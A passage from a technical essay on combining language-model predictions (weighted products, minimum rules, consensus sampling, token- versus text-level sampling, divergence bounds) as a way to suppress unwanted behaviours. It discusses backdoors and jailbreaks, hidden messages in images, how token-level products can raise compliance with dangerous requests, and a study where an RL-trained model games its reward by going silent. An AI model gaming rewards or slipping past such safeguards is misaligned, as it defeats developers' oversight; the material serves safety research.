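The proof has two steps. First, a generalised mean of order zero or above is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average of the members' log-probabilities. Second, a generalised mean of order one or below is at most the ordinary average, which sums to one, so Z is at most one and dividing by it never lowers a probability. Both steps also hold for unequal weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

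Outside that range, one of the steps fails. Razafindralambo and colleagues show that for every such order there are two distributions and an outcome for which the combination does worse than the average member. For orders below zero, this happens where the members disagree. Suppose one classifier gives the correct answer 90% and another gives it 1%. Taking the minimum and rescaling gives the correct answer 9.1%, for a loss of 2.40, while the average of the members' losses is 2.36. Their proof for negative orders compares values before rescaling, even though rescaling reduces the combination's loss. In their example of two distant bell curves, rescaling makes up only about half of the shortfall, so the conclusion still holds.

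Above one, the failure occurs where the members agree on the probability of the correct answer. If two classifiers both give the correct answer 90% but divide the remaining 10% differently, taking the larger of the two probabilities for each answer gives a total above one, and rescaling lowers the correct answer's probability to 86.5%.

Within the guaranteed range, only the product has no limit on how far its loss can exceed the main model's. For an order τ between 0 and 1, the argument for the linear mixture still applies, and the loss exceeds the main model's by at most (1/τ) · log(1/(1−w)). At τ = 0.5 with equal weights, that limit is 1.39 nats. In the two-token case above, where the product's loss was 5.8, the rule with τ = 0.5 has a loss of 1.07. In the three-token example, it gives the unwanted token a probability of about 3%, between the product's and the mixture's. An intermediate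 order might suit a developer who wants to suppress unwanted tokens somewhat but cannot rule out occasional severe disagreements between the models.

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the family on three classification tasks: small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and film reviews (IMDb). For each task they trained an ensemble of ten networks with the same design and different random starting points, and repeated this five times. In all three tasks, every order from 0 to 1 had a lower log loss than the individual networks, and the minimum had a higher one. The best order was about 1.2 to 1.6 on the photographs, 0.3 to 0.5 on the skin lesions and 0.6 to 1 on the reviews. Neither the product nor the linear mixture was consistently better.

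The result on the photographs shows that an order outside the guaranteed range can still be the best choice on average. A more serious limitation for a capable model paired with a corrective one is that the ten networks were about equally good, so doing better than the average member was nearly the same as doing better than the best. When q is much weaker than p, a combination can satisfy the theorem and still be clearly worse than p.

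### From lower loss to better output

A lower log loss need not mean better answers. Suppose two models face two questions, each with two possible answers. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on the first question and 10% on the second, and the other does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.20. Combining them with equal weights, by product or by linear mixture, gives each correct answer 50%. The loss falls to 0.69, but only because the combination never puts 90% on a wrong answer, and a sampled answer is still right half the time.

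Chan and colleagues generalize this to linear mixtures of whole answers. The chance that a sampled answer is correct is the weighted average of the members' chances, so it can't exceed the better member's chance, however much the log loss improves. This limit doesn't apply to the product. For example, if two models each give the correct answer 40%, and one gives two wrong answers 50% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 50%, the product with a weight of one half on each model gives the correct answer 47%.

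Image generation can directly test whether better likelihood brings better output. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a network that estimates the gradient of the log-probability, called the score. Averaging the scores of several networks is the counterpart of an equal-weight product, because the gradient of the product's logarithm is the average of the members' gradients. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five such networks on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and four on larger pictures of faces (FFHQ). They judged the images mainly by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

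Averaging reduced the training loss on the small photographs from 0.0284 to 0.0280 and improved the likelihood, but it did not improve the images. Their FID (lower is better) was 4.98, compared with 4.79 for the average single network and 4.65 for the best. On faces, averaging gave an FID of 23.4, slightly better than the average network's 24.2 but worse than the best one's 21.7. Picking one network at random for each image, which amounts to a linear mixture, gave 20.4 on faces, better than the best single network, but 4.93 on the photographs, worse than the average one.

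One explanation is that loss and image quality depend on different things. During training, the loss dropped early and then levelled off, while FID kept improving. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, small but large enough to change the loss by about as much as averaging did, FID changed erratically. Averaging helped weak, briefly trained networks, but it helped less as the networks improved and eventually did harm.

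Another of their experiments is closer to the case of models with different abilities, because each of five networks trained without two of the ten classes of photograph. Averaging their scores gave an FID of 7.13, better than the 9.65 of the individual networks, but picking one network at random gave 5.86. A single network trained on all ten classes had an FID of 4.79. The researchers suggest that averaging concentrates on images that all the networks can produce, and so loses classes that only some of them learned.

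These results do not carry over directly to text. Averaging scores at each step does not sample from the product of the networks' image distributions, because adding noise and then multiplying gives a different result from multiplying and then adding noise. With language models, a developer can compute the next-token product exactly and sample from it, so the loss formula describes the distribution that produces each token. FID also measures how a whole collection of images looks, whereas many text tasks have right or wrong answers. The study is good evidence that a small gain in likelihood can fail to improve the output, but weak evidence about whether products of language models produce worse text.

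The formulas alone give a more specific reason for caution with text. Suppose that in a passage of 120 tokens, 119 of the predictions resemble the middle row of the first table, where the product's loss is 0.053 nats below the main model's, and one resembles the two-token case, where it is 5.7 nats above. The product's loss is 6.3 nats lower over the 119 tokens and 5.7 nats higher on the remaining one, so its total loss is 0.6 nats lower. But if that one token is the result of a calculation, the main model gets it right 90% of the time and the product 0.3%.

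## Which behaviours survive multiplication and which are suppressed

A behaviour, such as insulting the user or getting a sum right, usually corresponds to many possible outputs. Let E be the set of those outputs, and let p(E) be the total probability the main model gives them. The probability r(E) that the product gives them has a simple upper limit in terms of p(E) and q(E). The outputs can be single tokens, as in most of the examples below, or whole texts, as long as one rescales the product once over all texts.

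### A limit for any behaviour

Inside E, divide each p(x) by p(E). The result is a distribution over E alone, which describes how the main model divides its probability among the different ways of showing the behaviour. Do the same with q, and let Z_E be the normaliser of the weighted product of these two smaller distributions. Then

r(E) = p(E)^(1−w) · q(E)^w · Z_E / Z

Z_E can't exceed one, for the same reason that Z can't, so

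r(E) ≤ p(E)^(1−w) · q(E)^w / Z

The two sides are equal when both models divide E in the same proportions, which is always true if E is a single token.

Suppose the behaviour is rare in the second model only, with p(E) = 0.1 and q(E) = one in a million, and the models agree on the proportions of everything else. The product shows the behaviour about 0.03% of the time at w = 0.5, but about 3% of the time at w = 0.1, because each tenfold reduction in q(E) lowers the limit by a factor of only 10^w. A small weight sacrifices little ability, but it requires a second model that almost never misbehaves.

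If both members give a behaviour a probability of at most 0.001, the product gives it at most 0.001/Z. The behaviour therefore stays rare when Z is near one, but when the members disagree strongly, Z is small and the limit is weak. In the earlier example of two models with different favourite tokens, Z was about 0.04, so a token that both models gave 2% had a probability of 50% in the product.

If a behaviour is common in both members, the upper limit on its probability in the product can exceed one, which makes the limit uninformative. Applying the same limit to the outputs outside E gives a lower limit on the behaviour's probability. If both models behave well 99% of the time, the product behaves well at least 1 − 0.01/Z of the time, which is 98.95% at Z = 0.956 but only 90% at Z = 0.1.

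### Two bad models with a clean product

The limit applies even if both members have bad behaviour. Vyas and colleagues give an example in which both members sometimes recite memorised text but their product never does. A developer splits a data set in two and trains a model on each half. Each model memorises one text from its half, outputs that text with probability 0.5, never outputs the other model's memorised text, and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models learned.

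At w = 0.5, both memorised texts get a probability of zero, because one factor is zero for each of them. Only the shared distribution remains, and rescaling doubles the probability of every output in it. Vyas and colleagues point out that the minimum rule gives the same result here.

Real language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero. If each model gave the other's memorised text a probability of one in a million, the product would output each of the two texts about 0.14% of the time, still far less than 50%.

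The example works because the two models have different flaws. Suppose both halves of the data also contained a third text, and each model recited it 10% of the time, leaving 40% for the shared harmless outputs. Removing the other two texts would then double the probability of every remaining output, raising the third text's to 20%.

### Shared flaws grow

Rescaling can raise a shared flaw by more than that. Take two models with the distributions (0.30, 0.69, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.01, 0.69), where the first token is the unwanted one. They agree on it exactly and disagree about the rest. At w = 0.5:

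- first token: √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.300
- second token: √(0.69 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083
- third token: √(0.01 × 0.69) ≈ 0.083

These sum to Z ≈ 0.466, so the unwanted token rises from 30% to 64%. The linear mixture leaves it at 30%.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found that language models widely shared errors on one task. They gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in the United States and had them rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with value-added measures, which estimate how much each teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results predicted. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the observers' ratings.

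Hardy and Kim then tried two ways of combining models: weighting each model by its score on tests of teaching knowledge, and keeping only the lessons that three models rated the same. Neither improved the agreement between the ratings and what pupils learned, and both often made it worse, especially for how teachers handled pupils' mistakes and managed behaviour. Choosing a different model or prompt didn't reliably help either. The choice of model on its own accounted for about 7% of the variation in the errors, and the choice of prompt for about 2%.

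The study combined finished ratings rather than token probabilities, so it doesn't test the weighted product. Value-added measures are also noisy, as Hardy and Kim acknowledge, and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom. Still, keeping only unanimous ratings resembles a product because both favour what the members share, which in this study included an error.

The distinction also matters for deliberate attacks. A backdoor, planted during training, makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, note that an attacker facing a combination of models may have to plant the same backdoor in several of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method of combining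 models, which also relies on agreement, to do more against backdoors than against jailbreaks.

### Abilities that only one member has

Multiplication suppresses an ability found in only one member just as it suppresses a flaw found in only one member. Suppose there is only one wrong answer, and the main model gives the right answer a probability of 90% while the second model gives it 1%. The odds of the right answer are then 9 to 1 in the main model and 1 to 99 in the second. In the product at w = 0.5, they are about 0.3 to 1, so the right answer's probability falls to 23%. At w = 0.1, its probability is 82%.

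When several wrong answers are possible, the result depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the main model gives probabilities (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), where the first answer is right, and the second model gives (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The probabilities of the right answer are unchanged, but the second model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer to which the main model gives only 0.001. At w = 0.5 the right answer now gets 60%. A weak second model does the most damage when it puts its probability on wrong answers to which the main model also gives relatively high probability.

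A second model that doesn't know the answer does less harm than one that is confidently wrong. Suppose the first model gives the right answer 90% and the second gives each of two answers 50%. The right answer then has a probability of 75% in the product at w = 0.5 and 88% at w = 0.1. It is still the most likely answer, so the drop doesn't affect a developer who always takes the top answer, but one who samples will get the wrong answer more often than with the first model alone. A uniform second model acts like a higher temperature. Exponents of 1 and w would keep the right answer at 90%, but the guarantees so far assume exponents that sum to one.

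For the product to suppress only the unwanted behaviour, its members must disagree about that behaviour. Where ability matters, they must agree, or the second model, q, must be nearly indifferent between the candidates. A safe model can therefore be a poor choice for q. A small model trained only on harmless text may never write insults, but if it is also confidently wrong about algebra, the product will lose algebra too.

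### Agreement on tokens and agreement on meaning

Multiplication can suppress a behaviour that two models share if they phrase it differently, because it combines the probabilities of individual tokens. In the earlier pair, (0.30, 0.69, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.01, 0.69), suppose the first token is "Sure", which begins an answer to a dangerous request, and the other two are "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", which begin refusals. Both models refuse 70% of the time, but their product refuses only 36% of the time, because each model gives a low probability to the other's most likely refusal word.

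If a developer first merged the two refusals into one outcome, both models would give (0.30, 0.70), and so would their product. The probability of compliance is therefore 30% if the synonyms are merged before multiplying and 64% if they are merged afterwards. A combination rule that gives the same result in either order has the marginalisation property, a long-standing topic in the literature on pooling expert opinions, which Genest and Zidek surveyed. *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (Genest, 1984) is about rules that have it. Unlike the weighted product, the linear mixture has this property, because an average of sums is the sum of the averages, and it gives 30% either way.

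The factor Z_E in the exact formula measures this effect. It is 0.24 for refusals, because the models divide their refusals between the two words in opposite ways, and 1 for compliance, which is a single token. The product therefore multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1/0.24, a little over four, in addition to the effect of the members' own probabilities of compliance.

The effect can also work in the developer's favour. Suppose two models each insult the user 30% of the time but prefer different insults, with probabilities (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) and (0.70, 0.01, 0.29) for no insult, the first insult and the second. Their product insults the user only 13% of the time. But this is luck, because the formula treats insults and refusals the same way. Even if a test shows that both members refuse a request equally often, their product may refuse it at a different rate. This problem should be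 smaller when the members phrase things alike, which is a reason to build both from the same starting model.

### Worst-case and average guarantees

Developers often have not directly measured p(E) or q(E) for the behaviour they fear, and may not have a list of the outputs it includes. They may know only that the combination stays within a certain divergence of a trusted model q. How much they can infer about a rare event from this bound depends on which divergence is used.

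Let s be any distribution. If its max-divergence from q is at most k, no output has more than e^k times its probability under q. Adding up over the outputs in E gives

s(E) ≤ e^k · q(E)

for every E, whether or not anyone thought of that behaviour in advance. Vyas and colleagues state this as a lemma, with k in bits and so with 2^k in place of e^k.

Their lemma for KL divergence also needs the assumption mentioned earlier, that the log-ratio log(s(x)/q(x)) stays close to its average. If, in draws from s, it stays within a fraction ε of that average except with probability δ, then

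s(E) ≤ e^((1+ε)k) · q(E) + δ

where k is again the limit on the divergence. The added δ matters most for rare events. If the log-ratio is unusual once in a thousand draws, the lemma can never show that a behaviour is rarer than one in a thousand, however rare it is under q.

Without the assumption there is a much weaker guarantee. Write a for s(E), and treat all outputs in E as one outcome and all others as a second. Grouping outcomes never increases KL divergence, so

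k ≥ a · log(a/q(E)) + (1−a) · log((1−a)/(1−q(E)))

The terms that involve only a, which are a · log a and (1−a) · log(1−a), sum to at least −log 2. The remaining term with 1−q(E) is never negative once one moves it to the numerator. Dropping it leaves k ≥ a · log(1/q(E)) − log 2, or

s(E) ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/q(E))

With a budget of 5 nats, the limit for an event that q produces once in a billion draws is 5.69/20.72, or about 27%. The limit is 41% for an event with a probability of one in a million under q, and 21% for one in a trillion. A max-divergence of 5 nats would cap the one-in-a-billion event at about one in seven million.

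The 27% is almost exactly attainable. A distribution that scales up the probability of every output in E until they total 26.9%, and scales the rest down to match, has a KL divergence of 5 nats from q. Its log-ratio is about 19.4 on outputs in E and −0.3 on all others. Because the log-ratio is never close to its average of 5, the assumption in the lemma by Vyas and colleagues fails completely.

Setting a KL budget for the weighted product does not remove this problem. Suppose the main model produces the one-in-a-billion event 25% of the time and otherwise agrees with q. Its KL divergence from q is about 4.6 nats, within the budget of 5, so the budget rule described earlier sets the weight to zero and leaves the behaviour at 25%. A fixed weight of 0.5 would reduce it to about one in 55,000. For a behaviour that q makes extremely rare, the event limit with a fixed weight can be far more informative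 than a KL limit, although it requires some estimate of p(E) and q(E).

### When the trusted model is only an imitation

A developer may actually trust a group of careful people, with q only a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such an imitator in KL divergence does not necessarily prevent behaviour that the people would avoid. They study reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward function. Developers often limit the trained model's KL divergence from its starting model to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward.

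Part of the argument is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. KL(people||imitator) is then only about 0.001. If the trained model equals the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. Training an imitator keeps KL(people||imitator) small, which is the wrong direction for ruling out such actions.

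Their main theorem concerns situations that the imitator has never seen. It assumes an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and maximises the reward afterwards. Past data can't distinguish the two. The variant has less weight only because its program is longer, by roughly the length needed to describe the event, the reward and how much of it to obtain. So the imitator still gives some probability to pure reward-seeking after the event, and a trained model can switch to it with a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence from the imitator.

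That penalty doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Another experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. A copy trained with reinforcement learning played a teacher, the original model played the student, and the reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. KL divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides were silent, staying silent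 added almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model as teacher to the 10-nat version about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version about 89%.

With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the imitator does in only one of every e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained model stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the human behaviour it was meant to resemble.

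Cohen and colleagues concede that their ideal imitator is unrealistic and that the experiment doesn't test every step of the argument, including whether the behaviours with the highest reward are simple. Silence was simple and earned a good reward, but not because it was optimal. It was also unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. In defence of KL limits, the theorem allows for budgets tight enough to exclude the switch, although nobody knows how to find one in practice. The obvious alternative, a limit on total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), is worse, because Cohen and colleagues prove that under it only the actions that maximise reward gain probability, even if the trusted model is perfect.

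The most relevant reply for weighted products is that reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward within the budget, whereas a product combines two existing models. Suppose we treat a whole conversation as one outcome, and the main model goes silent in 90% of conversations, the second does so in one in 22,000, and they otherwise agree. The divergence is 8.7 nats, so a budget of 10 nats would leave the main model unchanged, but the product at w = 0.5 goes silent in only 2% of conversations. The objection about imitators still applies, because that 2% depends on how often the second model goes silent, which it may do even if the people it imitates never would.

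Cohen and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how the people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one of these hypotheses is true, no action gets more probability than the people would give it, so any KL limit relative to this imitator also holds relative to the people. The probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody can yet compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

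### Taking the minimum, with and without rescaling

The minimum rule applies the same idea to two models and is the extreme case of the generalised means discussed earlier. The probability it gives any behaviour E is at most the smaller of p(E) and q(E), divided by the rule's own normaliser. The product's upper bound uses the weighted geometric mean of p(E) and q(E) instead of the smaller value. The minimum rule is therefore stricter than the product about behaviours that only one member has, whether flaws or abilities, and it has no weight to favour the main model.

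Rescaling causes the same problem as in the product. In the shared-flaw example, the minimum of the two distributions is (0.30, 0.01, 0.01), which sums to 0.32. After rescaling, the unwanted token has probability 94%.

Kalai and colleagues avoid much of this by letting the system decline to answer. Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models and a number s of them that the developer believes to be safe, without having to know which ones. Each round works as follows:

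1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability of that output under all k models.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values, divided by the average of all k.

If no output has passed after R rounds, the system abstains. For two models with s = 1, a single round applies the minimum rule without the rescaling. It returns each output with the smaller of the two probabilities the models assign to it, and abstains with the remaining probability.

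The table compares the rules on three examples from this section, with w = 0.5 for the product.

| Example | Linear mixture | Product | Minimum, rescaled | Consensus sampling, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text: 50% in one model, one in a million in the other | 25% | 0.14% | 0.0002% | 0.0001%, abstains 50% |
| Shared flaw: 30% in both | 30% | 64% | 94% | 30%, abstains 68% |
| Right answer: 90% in one model, 1% in the other | 45.5% | 23% | 9% | 1%, abstains 89% |

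Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. Like the max-divergence limit, this holds even if no one has defined which outputs are unsafe. More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee. The method passes on flaws that all the models share. With two rounds, the probability of the shared flaw in the table rises to 50%, against a limit of 60%. The guarantee is useful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R.

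The method also loses abilities that too few models share. Kalai and colleagues accept this as unavoidable because a lone "genius" model might be the malicious one. Using a weighted product with a small w rests on the opposite assumption, that the main model's judgement can be trusted on most things and the second model is needed only as a correction. The last row of the table shows what can be lost, although an abstention does less harm than a wrong answer if someone else can take over.

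Kalai and his co-workers focus mainly on harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an innocent-looking image. In an experiment with 30 image prompts, two sources produced ordinary images from the same model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number one time in three. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, zero unsafe images in 30 prompts is still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 12%. The setup also favoured consensus sampling, because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly.

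Separately trained models agree much less. The abstention rate depends on overlap, the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each one. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. It takes 44 rounds to bring that below 1%, and by then the limit on risk is 44 times the safe models' own risk. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstentions by storing the rejected outputs. If every round fails, the system flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of the stored outputs. The original guarantee doesn't cover these stored outputs, so they need a separate one.

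An overlap of 0.2 may be far too optimistic for long texts. Two models that agree fairly well on each token can give almost any particular page very different probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap may shrink exponentially with length. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions or tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas, where safe models have fewer ways to say the same thing.

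## From single tokens to whole texts

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, including the marker that ends the text. A developer can combine two models at the level of tokens or of whole texts. The token-level product takes the weighted product of their next-token probabilities at each step and rescales it before drawing the next token. The text-level product takes the weighted product of their probabilities for complete texts and rescales once, over all possible texts. The two methods usually give different distributions, even with the same members and the same weight.

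### What rescaling at every step removes

Let x be a text of n tokens, and write Z_t for the normaliser at step t, given the tokens before it. Multiplying the token-level formula over all steps gives

r_token(x) = p(x)^(1−w) · q(x)^w / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

The text-level product is

r_text(x) = p(x)^(1−w) · q(x)^w / Z_text

where Z_text is the sum of p(y)^(1−w) · q(y)^w over all texts y. The numerators are the same, so

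r_token(x) / r_text(x) = Z_text / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

Z_text is the same for every text, but each per-token normaliser depends on the preceding tokens. It is at most one, and it is smaller where the models disagree. Compared with the text-level product, the token-level product therefore favours texts along which the models disagree. At a step where they disagree, every candidate token has a low unscaled value, but rescaling brings the total back to one, which removes the penalty for reaching that step.

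Take an invented example with three possible texts. Both models open with "a" 60% of the time and with "Carl" 40% of the time. After "Carl", both always continue with "Sagan". After "a", the main model writes "scientist" 98% of the time and "novelist" 2%, and the second model does the reverse. At w = 0.5:

| Text | Main model p | Second model q | Token-level product | Text-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
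| a scientist | 58.8% | 1.2% | 30% | 14.8% |
| a novelist | 1.2% | 58.8% | 30% | 14.8% |
| Carl Sagan | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70.4% |

The models agree on the first token, so the token-level product keeps its probabilities at 60% and 40%. After "a", the unscaled values are √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14 for each continuation. They sum to 0.28, so rescaling makes them 50% each. In the text-level product, the unscaled values are 0.084 for each text that starts with "a" and 0.4 for "Carl Sagan", so Z_text is 0.568. The probability of starting with "a" falls from 60% to 30% because the models disagree about what follows it.

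To get the same result one token at a time, a developer would have to multiply each candidate's unscaled value by the sum of the unscaled products over every way of finishing the text after that candidate. Here that sum is 0.28 after "a" and 1 after "Carl". It measures how much the models agree on the rest of the text, and the token-level product leaves it out.

When a main model is combined with a corrective, this factor can help by lowering the probability of openings that lead to an insult only the main model would write. It can also do harm, because it lowers the probability of starting a calculation that only the main model can finish.

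Even without the factor, a token-level product can strongly suppress long passages, because small reductions in probability compound across tokens. Suppose the main model gives each token of a 50-token memorised passage 99% probability, the second model gives each 5%, and both put the rest on a single alternative. The main model alone completes the passage 61% of the time. At w = 0.5 the product still gives each token about 70%, but it completes the passage only about once in 78 million attempts. At w = 0.1 it completes the passage 35% of the time.

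### A test with two prompts

Chan and colleagues measured the difference in their GPT-2 experiment with the physicist and author prompts. They searched for completions ending in a full stop, keeping those with the highest token-level product, until they had 200. They scored each completion with both the token-level and the text-level product. Since nobody can sum over all texts, they normalized the text-level product over these 200 alone, which doesn't change the ratios between their scores.

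The token-level product gave relatively more probability to "a great guy." and less to "Carl Sagan." A word like "a" is a plausible next token after either prompt, so it gets a high probability at the first step regardless of what has to follow it.

As a check, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is" and computed its probability for each of the 200 completions. These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the text-level product. The correlation with the token-level product was 0.090, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

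The gap is striking, but it comes from a single pair of prompts on a small, old model. The search selected the 200 completions by their token-level score, so they are not a neutral sample. Both members were also the same model with different prompts, which is a milder case than combining a capable model with a weaker one.

### Sampling from the text-level product

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens, so computing Z_text directly is out of the question. Chan and colleagues approximate the text-level product with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that grows many texts in parallel and keeps a running weight for each. These weights belong to the texts and are separate from the exponent w. The procedure is:

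1. Start with M empty texts, called particles, with equal weights.
2. Propose: extend each unfinished text by one token drawn from a distribution that is easy to sample. The token-level product is the best choice for this, because it minimises the variance of the weights at each step.
3. Weight: multiply each text's weight by the unscaled product for the new token, divided by the probability of proposing it. When the proposal is the token-level product, this ratio is simply Z_t.
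4. Resample: if the weights have become too uneven, draw M texts from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again.
5. Repeat until every text has ended, then draw one of them in proportion to its weight.

The weights restore exactly the factor that rescaling removed. Suppose six of ten particles in the invented example begin with "a" and four with "Carl". After the second token, each of the six has a weight of 0.28 and each of the four has a weight of 1. "Carl Sagan" then has 4 / 5.68, or 70.4%, of the total weight, as in the text-level product.

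Chan and colleagues used the effective sample size to decide when to resample. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it equals M when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one text has nearly all the weight. They resampled whenever it fell below 90% of M. In the example it is 7.2, which is low enough to trigger resampling.

The method corrects for a disagreement only after the texts reach it. If all ten particles had begun with "a", reweighting could not have recovered "Carl Sagan". With a single particle there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to the token-level product.

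The number of particles needed can be large. Chan and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that weighting complete samples without resampling requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. At a divergence of 10 nats, that is about 22,000 samples. In their own tests, approximation quality levelled off at about 10 to 25 particles, and switching resampling off barely changed the accuracy. But several of the tasks had short outputs, such as database queries and sorted lists of words, so these numbers may not hold for texts of several pages.

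Even then, generation is much slower than with a single model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds to write one JSON object (a structured data record) on its own. The token-level product of two prompts took 1.93 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75. Two prompts should only double the computation, so the implementation probably accounts for much of the increase from 0.33 to 1.93 seconds. Chan and colleagues also report that approximating the text-level product more closely improved accuracy on some tasks.

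### Divergences add up along the text

Limits on KL divergence also change with length. For any distribution s over texts, the log-ratio of s to q for a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

log(s(x)/q(x)) = Σ log(s(x_t | earlier tokens) / q(x_t | earlier tokens))

Averaging over texts drawn from s gives the chain rule:

KL(s||q) = Σ average of KL_t(s||q)

where KL_t is the divergence between the two next-token distributions at step t, and the average runs over the earlier tokens as s would write them. If the divergence at each step is at most k, the total over T tokens is at most k · T.

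In the three-token example at w = 0.5, the product's divergence from the second model was 0.0175 nats. If every prediction diverged by this amount, the total would be 3.5 nats over 200 tokens and 35 nats over 2,000. If q produces an event in one text in a billion, the limit derived earlier for rare events caps the event's probability in the product at 20% for a 200-token text. For a 2,000-token text, the limit exceeds 100% and so doesn't constrain the probability.

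Keeping the total fixed requires giving the second model more weight in longer texts. A total of 5 nats allows 0.025 nats per token over 200 tokens, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.45 in the three-token example. Over 2,000 tokens, it allows 0.0025 nats per token, and the weight rises to about 0.74.

He et al. first state their budget problem for whole texts, with a limit K on the total divergence from the trusted model. The solution is a weighted product over whole texts, by the same identity used for single predictions. Since they cannot compute this product, they give each token its own limit and solve the problem token by token, again with a weighted product. The chain rule guarantees that the total divergence stays within K if the token limits sum to no more than K, but the result may not be as close to the main model as the budget would allow.

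An equal limit at every token wastes whatever the easy tokens leave unused. He and colleagues therefore let the unspent allowance accumulate. With k = K/T, the limit at step t is

k_t = t · k − (divergence spent at earlier steps)

The running total never exceeds t · k, so the total over the text stays within K. But the limit at a single step can be much looser than k. Suppose k is 0.1 and the models agree exactly on the first three tokens, so the allowance at the fourth is 0.4. If the fourth prediction is the three-token example, where KL(p||q) is 0.375, the main model's distribution fits within the allowance and the unwanted token keeps its full 10%. A fixed limit of 0.1 would have reduced it to 3.6%. Saving allowance helps when the large disagreements are mostly useful knowledge and hurts when they are mostly the habit the developer wants to remove.

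One of the guarantees for single predictions, KL(r||p) ≤ KL(q||p), does not carry over to whole texts written with the token-level product. Over a whole text, the left side averages over openings written by the product, and the right side averages over openings written by the second model. The product may often write openings that the second model seldom writes and after which the two models disagree strongly, so its total divergence from the main model can be larger than the second model's. The text-level product keeps the guarantee.

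### When the vocabularies differ

All of this assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, compared three models of similar size on 5,000 common English words. Any two of them split only 40% to 60% of the words the same way.

Even when two models' vocabularies share a token, multiplying their probabilities for it can combine predictions about different events. Suppose one model writes the name "Sofia" as "So" followed by "fia", and the other has a single token for the whole name. The first model's probability for "So" includes the cases where it goes on to write "Sofia", while the second model's probability for "So" excludes them.

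A model also predicts badly after a split that its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would never make. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with OLMo 2, a small open model. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, although the extra letters should make "world" more likely. The tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so the token " wor" was never followed by "ld" in the training data.

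Hayase and colleagues solve both problems by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text. It has 256 possible values, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. Their method, ByteSampler, works out the next byte as follows:

1. List the token sequences that spell out the text so far, allowing only the last token to run past its end.
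2. Keep only those sequences that the model's tokenizer could have produced.
3. Compute each sequence's probability under the model, and add up the probabilities of all sequences that have the same next byte.
4. Divide by the total.

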